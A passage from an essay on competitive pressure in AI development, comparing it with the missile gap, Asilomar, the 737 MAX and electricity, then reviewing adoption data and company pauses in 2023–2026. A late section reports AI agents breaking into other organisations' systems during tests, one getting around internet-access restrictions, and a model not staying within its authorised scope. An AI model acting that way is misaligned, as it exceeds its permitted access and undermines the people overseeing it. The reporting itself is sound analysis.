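Accounts of the missile gap often oversimplify what American analysts knew in 1961. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, as recalling that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet missiles, but analysts settled on that number only later. In September 1961, they had good coverage of only a little over half the likely areas. They also thought that the Soviet Union wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable and had been working on a better missile since about 1958. A later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The Americans were therefore badly wrong about the timing, but not about whether their rival would build missiles. This is good evidence that they hurried more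 than they needed to, but weaker evidence that waiting would have prevented a race.

Governments have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it, so dismissing every warning of a race would have been a mistake. However, the American project was itself part of the reason the Soviets moved so quickly, because they used secrets stolen from it.

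AI is easier to observe than Soviet missiles in one respect, because anyone can test a model once a company has released it. Work that a company keeps internal is harder to observe, since satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries could each believe they were ahead. A country can also fake AI progress fairly easily, and its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match it.

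### Asilomar and the scientists who paused

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments might accidentally create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own rules in 1976 and required its grantees to follow them.

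These scientists were rivals too, since the first to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. But the pause lasted only months and covered only some experiments, so nobody lost much by joining it. Laboratories published their results, which made cheating hard to hide, and one agency funded enough of them that it could punish those who broke its rules. The researchers were also the people most likely to be infected by a dangerous microbe. In the terms used earlier, this was close to a stag hunt, and the grant rules later reduced the gain from rushing.

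An AI company that pauses can lose customers and investors as well as credit, and its product would hurt other people before its managers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Biotechnology offers only a limited test of this claim, because Genentech, the first company founded to sell the products of recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, after scientists had already agreed on the rules. AI companies would have to reach agreement when they already have commercial interests at stake. Their small number is an advantage, however, and a government could take the place of the grant agency by making a licence depend on good behaviour.

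In the same decade, by contrast, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but suspected that the United States would cheat. The United States had in fact given up its own weapons. Scientists in open laboratories could restrain themselves while a government that feared a rival did not, even though both used some of the same techniques.

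### Boeing and Airbus

Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling airliner, in December 2010. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, an old design with larger engines. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, relying on a reading from a single sensor. False readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

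In its final report, published in September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo and had compromised safety to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without putting pilots through expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required it. Featuring the plane's new software prominently in the pilots' manual would have made that requirement more likely, and Boeing left it out. Boeing also didn't tell the regulator that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic.

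The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime without a software fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

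The inquiry into Boeing's 737 MAX crashes is stronger evidence than most historical comparisons because investigators could read internal messages and question the engineers. They could trace how pressure from a sales contract affected a decision about a manual, instead of inferring the effect of rivalry from its having preceded the crashes. But Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster, and flying became much safer over decades in which manufacturers competed hard. Competition was dangerous at Boeing in combination with concealment and weak supervision.

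Like Boeing, the leading AI companies have few rivals, high costs of entry and products whose flaws outsiders can't easily see, but they have had much lighter supervision than Boeing. The main difference is what happens after a failure. Two crashes of the same aircraft model were impossible to miss, and regulators grounded the fleet (for 20 months in the United States). If an AI system gives slightly bad advice to millions of people, nobody may notice a pattern, and after an irreversible catastrophe it would be too late to withdraw the system.

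### Electricity and the spread of useful technologies

The comparisons so far concern who builds a technology first and how carefully. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first matters less than people think. According to the IMF's 2024 review of the book, he opposes the "leading sectors" theory that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries before others do.

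Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, which are useful in nearly every part of an economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he gives electricity as an example and says that such technologies have their impact only when they reach their potential users. Britain's industrial revolution is one of his main cases. He says in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands through the slow spread of iron machinery across its whole economy, although the fast growth of cotton mills gets the attention.

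Electricity shows why a new technology can take so long to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Owners had built their factories around one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the work.

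If AI spreads like this, an eight-month lead in building the best model matters little to a country whose hospitals and factories need 20 years to reorganise. The country should train engineers and help ordinary firms use AI, and it has time to test new models first. Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, according to The Wire China. Others think a contest to spread AI suits China, which has a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data.

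The comparison with electricity fails if AI can do its own research, because AI that improves its own successors, as electricity could not, might make a short lead grow. Ding's evidence also comes from a handful of industrial revolutions, in which the winning countries had other advantages, and it concerns economic power, not safety. A government that accepts his argument could still start a race to adopt AI, and push banks and armies to hand decisions over to it before anyone understands the effects.

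### What each case would tell Alder

| | Competitors | Visibility of progress | Cost of entry | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Two states, one of which gave up early | Almost none | Very high | Civilians, eventually in every country |
| Early long-range missiles | Two states | Very low until satellites | Very high | Both populations and their neighbours |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Many laboratories | High | Low | Researchers first, then the public |
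| 737 MAX | Two manufacturers | Planes visible, software flaws hidden | Very high | Passengers and crew |
| Electricity | Many firms and countries | High | High for suppliers, lower for users | Mostly workers and users |
| Advanced AI | A few leading firms, two leading states | Released models visible, internal ones hidden | High for developers, low for users | Customers and outsiders, possibly everyone |

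No earlier case matches AI in every respect, so the choice of case can determine the advice. Suppose Alder's managers want to know whether to delay a release by three months. Someone who thinks of the missile gap will tell them to check how close Birch really is. Someone who thinks of Asilomar will suggest that all three companies wait together, and someone who thinks of Boeing will want an outsider to examine Alder's tests. Someone who agrees with Ding will say that three months hardly matters, and someone who thinks of the Soviet bomb of 1949 will tell Alder to hurry.

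Most of this advice is compatible, since Alder can check on Birch, propose a joint delay and let an outsider in. The main conflict is over how much a short lead is worth. We can't settle this from history, because no earlier technology could take over its inventors' work.

### Is it an arms race?

Many American politicians describe AI as an arms race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this language in both parties and argues that it has weakened domestic regulation. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI.

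Critics reply that wanting to lead in AI is different from racing to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge takes this view in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Rendall and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

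The absence of a state project to build AGI from published plans is weak evidence that none exists, because the Manhattan Project didn't appear in any either. Transformer makes a better argument, that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as such a project would probably require. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so modest spending could mean that China can't race rather than that it doesn't want to. Intentions are harder to establish than abilities here, as they were with the missiles.

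The critics also point out who gains from the label. In 2024, a campaign financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the US government's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Like the Air Force's high missile estimates, these warnings come from groups that stand to gain from them. That is a good reason to check them independently, though they could still be right. Transformer discloses an interest too, since its main funder also financed organisations that shaped the Biden administration's policy on AI and China.

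"Arms race" also covers several different claims. American AI companies are clearly racing one another, and the two governments are competing over chips and military uses of AI, but there is much less evidence that both governments are racing to superintelligence. Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may also speed up its rivals, whereas the word "race" implies that the leader can widen the gap by running faster. A government that lowers its safety standards to win may put unreliable systems into its own infrastructure and armed forces, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that an adversary could then exploit them.

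Even an inaccurate label can affect behaviour. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has. That would reduce the kind of error behind the missile gap, but only if the racers were in fact open. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

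There is a little direct evidence that calling AI development a race makes cooperation harder. The US government's 2025 plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. One remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed, and by the spring of 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. If China starts a crash programme, the best evidence of whether American talk of a race helped cause it would be the programme's timing and its officials' internal reasons. That evidence would probably be hard to get. Satellite photographs can't show why a government decided to build something, and American intelligence agencies needed four years and a new kind of satellite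 just to count the Soviet launchers.

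## Data on how firms and workers use AI under competition

Businesses have now used AI tools long enough for researchers to study some effects of competition directly from records, instead of comparing AI with missiles or aircraft. Suppose the bank that approves loans with Alder's system has a nearby rival. We would like to know whether the bank adopted the system because of what its rival did, whether its staff now check fewer loans themselves, and whether borrowers are better off. Researchers can partly answer these questions with existing data, mostly from industries other than banking.

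### How many firms use AI, and for how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function", so a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts as a user. The share of firms reporting AI use almost doubled between the two surveys, according to TechInformed. That increase came mostly from the change in wording, so a chart that joined the old and new answers would exaggerate the growth in AI use.

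Growth has been modest since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. About 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14 per cent of retailers.

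Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 per cent of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, and 66 per cent use it only to help with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses in the sample responded, so the figures could be off if AI users were more or less willing to respond than other firms. The share of firms that use AI also understates the share of people who work at such firms, because a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 5,000. In the paper, weighting firms by employment raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent.

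The consulting firm McKinsey reports much higher numbers. In its survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. But about a third of respondents worked for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which make up a tiny fraction of the firms in the Census survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents from these large companies were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

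Only 37 per cent of respondents thought AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, although 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. Both figures are people's own impressions. If they are right, competition may explain the gap, because firms whose rivals all have the same tool may have to pass the savings on to customers. But the same gap would appear if workers spent the time they saved on something of little value. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on prices and quality.

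### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They separate three processes: researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people change how they work to use the products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two processes have their own limits on how fast they can happen.

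Safety is one limit on the use of newer AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 ways organisations use predictions about people, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Simple methods are easier to check. They contrast these with a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in tests by its seller, the health-software company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

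The other limit is organisational, because much of what a firm knows is not written down and people need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can race each other to the bottom. They point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where others bore the harm from firms' poor safety until regulators intervened. They therefore expect races over AI in particular industries and want each industry's regulator to address the race in that industry. They exclude military AI from their argument.

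Self-driving cars are their main example of safety and success going together. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes, and they consider the fate of a fourth company, Tesla, undecided. But four companies are a small sample, and wealth or skill might make a company both safer and more successful. The Cruise case also depended on an authority that could notice crashes and revoke a licence, so it is better evidence that regulation works than that the market rewards safety on its own.

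The Census figures fit the slow view fairly well, since four in five American firms still reported no recent AI use in spring 2026. But they can't confirm a forecast that spans decades, and software development has changed far faster than average.

### One company's order to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would measure this by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company labelled almost no pull requests as AI-written before the order, and about 90 per cent by the end of that period.

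| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising with use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average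 effects of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

The delay in reaching the target supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about habits, but it lasted ten months rather than decades. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in parts created before 2022.

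Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level by April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, and their number grew about ninefold. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that if a person must approve every AI decision, either the person ends up "acting as a rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor wins. They expect firms to find better forms of control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. The company's automated reviewers may be one example. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did the share of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. But these measures don't capture security holes,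 service failures or code that nobody will understand in three years.

The target could not reveal such problems either, because it counted accepted changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. Paul Christiano's argument about measurable goals, described earlier, is about the same weakness on a much larger scale.

He and colleagues can't tell whether competition caused any of this, because they have no data on the company's rivals. Other firms have applied similar pressure. Shopify told all employees that it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt the tools. If managers everywhere set such targets because they fear falling behind, competition could weaken review across the industry. To find out, a study would have to compare companies that face different amounts of competition.

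### More code, but not more use

Faster coding helps customers only if it leads to software they want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each AI adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

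Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions for others to use).

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, where zero would mean that no amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A simple case shows how strong a limit this is. If code and human review are equally important at the start, and the amount of code doubles while review stays the same, finished output grows by a factor of

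(½ × 2⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.21

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Even with unlimited code, output would grow by only 26 per cent. Alder's customers could therefore have a system that writes code almost instantly and still have to wait for someone to check the code, which gives them a reason to skip the check.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, sharply at Apple but hardly at all at one of the others. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four, so the extra apps mostly divided the same amount of attention, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The study also leaves out any savings from software that companies write for themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues found that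 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had built something with AI coding tools instead of buying it.

AI coding tools also create work for people who did not choose them. A developer can produce a change in minutes that takes a project's maintainers an hour to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to acceptance. In both cases the author saves time and the reviewer spends more, so counting only the author's output exaggerates the benefit.

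### Petrol stations with the same kind of software

The software studies don't compare firms with and without competitors, but German petrol stations allow that comparison. Software that adjusts prices automatically became widely available to the stations in 2017. It is much older and narrower than the language models that kept prices high in laboratory markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested whether the software changed the stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

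Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred which ones did by looking for abrupt changes in how stations set prices, such as changing them more often or responding faster to a competitor. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, although a new manager could cause a similar change at a single station.

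Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't would still mislead, because a station might adopt it during a price war and then see its margin recover only because the war ended. Assad and colleagues therefore used each brand headquarters' adoption decisions to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters is unlikely to buy software for its whole network because of a price war near one station. The method works only if the headquarters didn't make another change at the same time that also affected margins.

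Adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors. This suggests the software did more than predict demand, because a station with no competitor would have profited from better predictions too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. In markets with two stations, a 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when one adopted and a 28 per cent increase when both did, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10.

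For the stations, this looks like a stag hunt. If only one of two rival stations buys the software, that station pays for it without raising the local margin, but if both buy it, they earn more at drivers' expense. The prices don't show how the software raises margins. It may have learned to avoid price wars, or it may match a rival's price cut so quickly that the cut no longer wins customers.

This study provides the best evidence in this section that AI's effect on the public can depend on how many competitors use it. Someone who studied one station at a time, or only stations whose competitors had not yet adopted the software, would have concluded that it was harmless.

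### When every applicant has the same tool

Written applications are one of the main ways job applicants compete, and AI has made them almost effortless to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies small programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid a price and send a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023, the site also added a tool that writes a proposal with one click.

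Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely the worker had tailored it to the job. Before ChatGPT, a better grade usually meant that the worker had spent longer on the proposal. Employers valued that effort because workers who made it were also more likely to finish the job well. In Galdin and Silbert's account, able workers found the effort easier than others did, so they put more of it into their proposals. Each extra point improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $9.

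By spring 2024, an extra grade point was worth only about $3. The average grade had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, but a good grade no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals from the site's own tool, higher grades were associated with less time spent. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success had fallen by more than half.

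No worker can solve this alone. Someone who goes back to writing proposals without the site's tool spends more time on them, and employers can't see who used it. Each applicant gains from a better proposal while employers can still learn something from proposals, but the gain disappears once everyone has a better one.

The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed all the information from the proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fall by 5 per cent. Workers as a group lose 4 per cent of their benefit from the market, even though they no longer spend time writing proposals. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires. Nobody observed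 these changes directly, and real proposals still contained some information.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found that cover letters on Freelancer.com lost value as a signal, but saw no evidence of a change in overall wages or in how often jobs were filled. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation, the number of hires falls by only 1.5 per cent, and most of the harm comes from changes in who gets hired, which market-wide averages don't show. Cui, Dias and Ye also followed the tool for only six months.

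A better cover letter may not help an applicant much. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter less. Employers can respond with live tests, or by paying someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest, as Galdin suggests in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Both would restore some of the lost information, but would take time or money that employers and applicants didn't have to spend before.

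### Who is missing from the data

People and firms choose whether to use AI, which can bias estimates of its benefit in either direction. At the software company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already producing far more than their coworkers before they used the tools, so a simple comparison would have attributed that existing difference to AI. In METR's (2026) experiment, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do some of their work without AI, as the experiment required. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is too low.

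The refusals are relevant to arguments about gradual loss of control, which assume that people will find it hard to take tasks back from AI. But a developer's dislike of working without AI doesn't show that a firm would go bankrupt without it. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Today's tools also need people in ways that AGI, as defined at the start, might not. Demirer and colleagues measured a bottleneck caused by people reviewing code and preparing releases. If AI could do those jobs reliably, the bottleneck would shrink, and a firm that insisted on human review would give up much more speed than it does now. The present figures could then badly understate the pressure to remove people. The petrol result may carry over better, since it depends more on rivals responding to each other's prices than on how capable the software is, but nobody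 has tested that with systems that can also negotiate, hire and invest.

The largest gap in the data is harm to people outside the companies. Assad and colleagues could estimate what drivers paid because petrol has a visible price. The software study doesn't cover what happened to the people whose data pass through unreviewed code, and GitHub's records don't show whether a hospital's system fails two years later. Researchers also depend on companies for access. Freelancer.com let Galdin and Silbert publish hiring rates only relative to an earlier level, and He and colleagues can't share their data at all. A company that had suffered a serious failure after cutting back on review would have less reason to give researchers access.

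## What AI companies and governments did under competitive pressure, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies keep most of their data private but announce many of their decisions. They publish safety policies and release dates, and in 2026 some of them paused part of their work. We can treat each decision as a case and compare it with what we would expect in a pure race. A company in a pure race slows down only if the delay helps its business, for example because a faulty product would drive customers away. It makes promises that don't put it at a disadvantage and drops them if they start to.

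In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Someone who wanted everyone to pause but expected nobody to do it might have done the same, so this is not clear evidence of hypocrisy. Cases in which a company gave up something valuable are the most informative.

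### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

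In a pure race, OpenAI would use any time it saved to release earlier. But shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. A researcher could compare the serious faults that testers found in each model with those that turned up after its release, though OpenAI would have to supply most of the records. If testers missed a growing share as the testing period shrank, automation didn't make up for the lost time.

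In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

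The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause makes some sense. If Birch's system will help anyone build a weapon, a customer Alder turns away can go to Birch, so Alder's refusal protects few people. The reasoning is weaker for harms that add up, because two careless systems can cause more accidents than one. And if Alder, Birch and Cedar all adopt such a clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all three. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard.

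Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's report on the change, the company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in almost the same way, choosing more safety the further ahead it is. I know of no clearer case of a company changing a safety promise because of its rivals.

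Yet Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos, at the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recounts a later claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company withheld it from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. That estimate is Amodei's own. The delay and the new policy are compatible, because a company with a lead can delay a release and still be ahead.

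### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

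Signing required little of the employees, because the statement asked for the option of slowing down but committed neither them nor their companies to use it. A company in a pure race could let its staff sign and carry on as before. Still, the statement is useful testimony about motives, because the signatories said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position similarly.

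The statement could also change behaviour if the companies are in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If Alder's managers learn that Birch's senior researchers want to be careful, and know that Birch has learned the same about Alder, each company has more reason to trust the other.

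### Pauses after agents reached real systems

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

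In September, OpenAI paused work again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. This time the pause covered most work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters.

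A company could shelve a product like that without much concern for the public, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the developer could face lawsuits. The training pauses are better evidence that speed wasn't the only concern. A company that cared only about speed would withhold the faulty product but keep training in private, where rivals couldn't see its progress. But the pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents. They also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing other models. It began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

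### Amodei's first plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as companies increasingly used it to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

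His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether staff followed the safety practices the company claimed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

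The replies came quickly. The Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and saying that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

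The companies matched the cheapest step and only discussed the expensive one. Karnofsky had described a similar pattern in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. When animal-welfare campaigners asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, many agreed after a few protests because the change was cheap. Karnofsky estimated that the companies had kept perhaps half or more of their promises. He wanted people to look for similarly cheap measures that would make AI safer without making a company lose the race.

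Evaluators may achieve more than their cost suggests, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other back only if they quickly learn what their rivals are doing. But an evaluator who finds a company racing can't make it stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced systems, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described this as self-policing. The Accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October, he named Jay Clayton, his national intelligence director, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

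Companies in a pure race would willingly sign such a document, since it doesn't limit their speed and breaking it carries no fixed penalty. In Gan's model, audits of this kind can lower the danger without ending the race. Someone also has to act on bad results. A grant agency could withdraw funding from the scientists who accepted the Asilomar rules, but no body has that power over the Accord's signatories.

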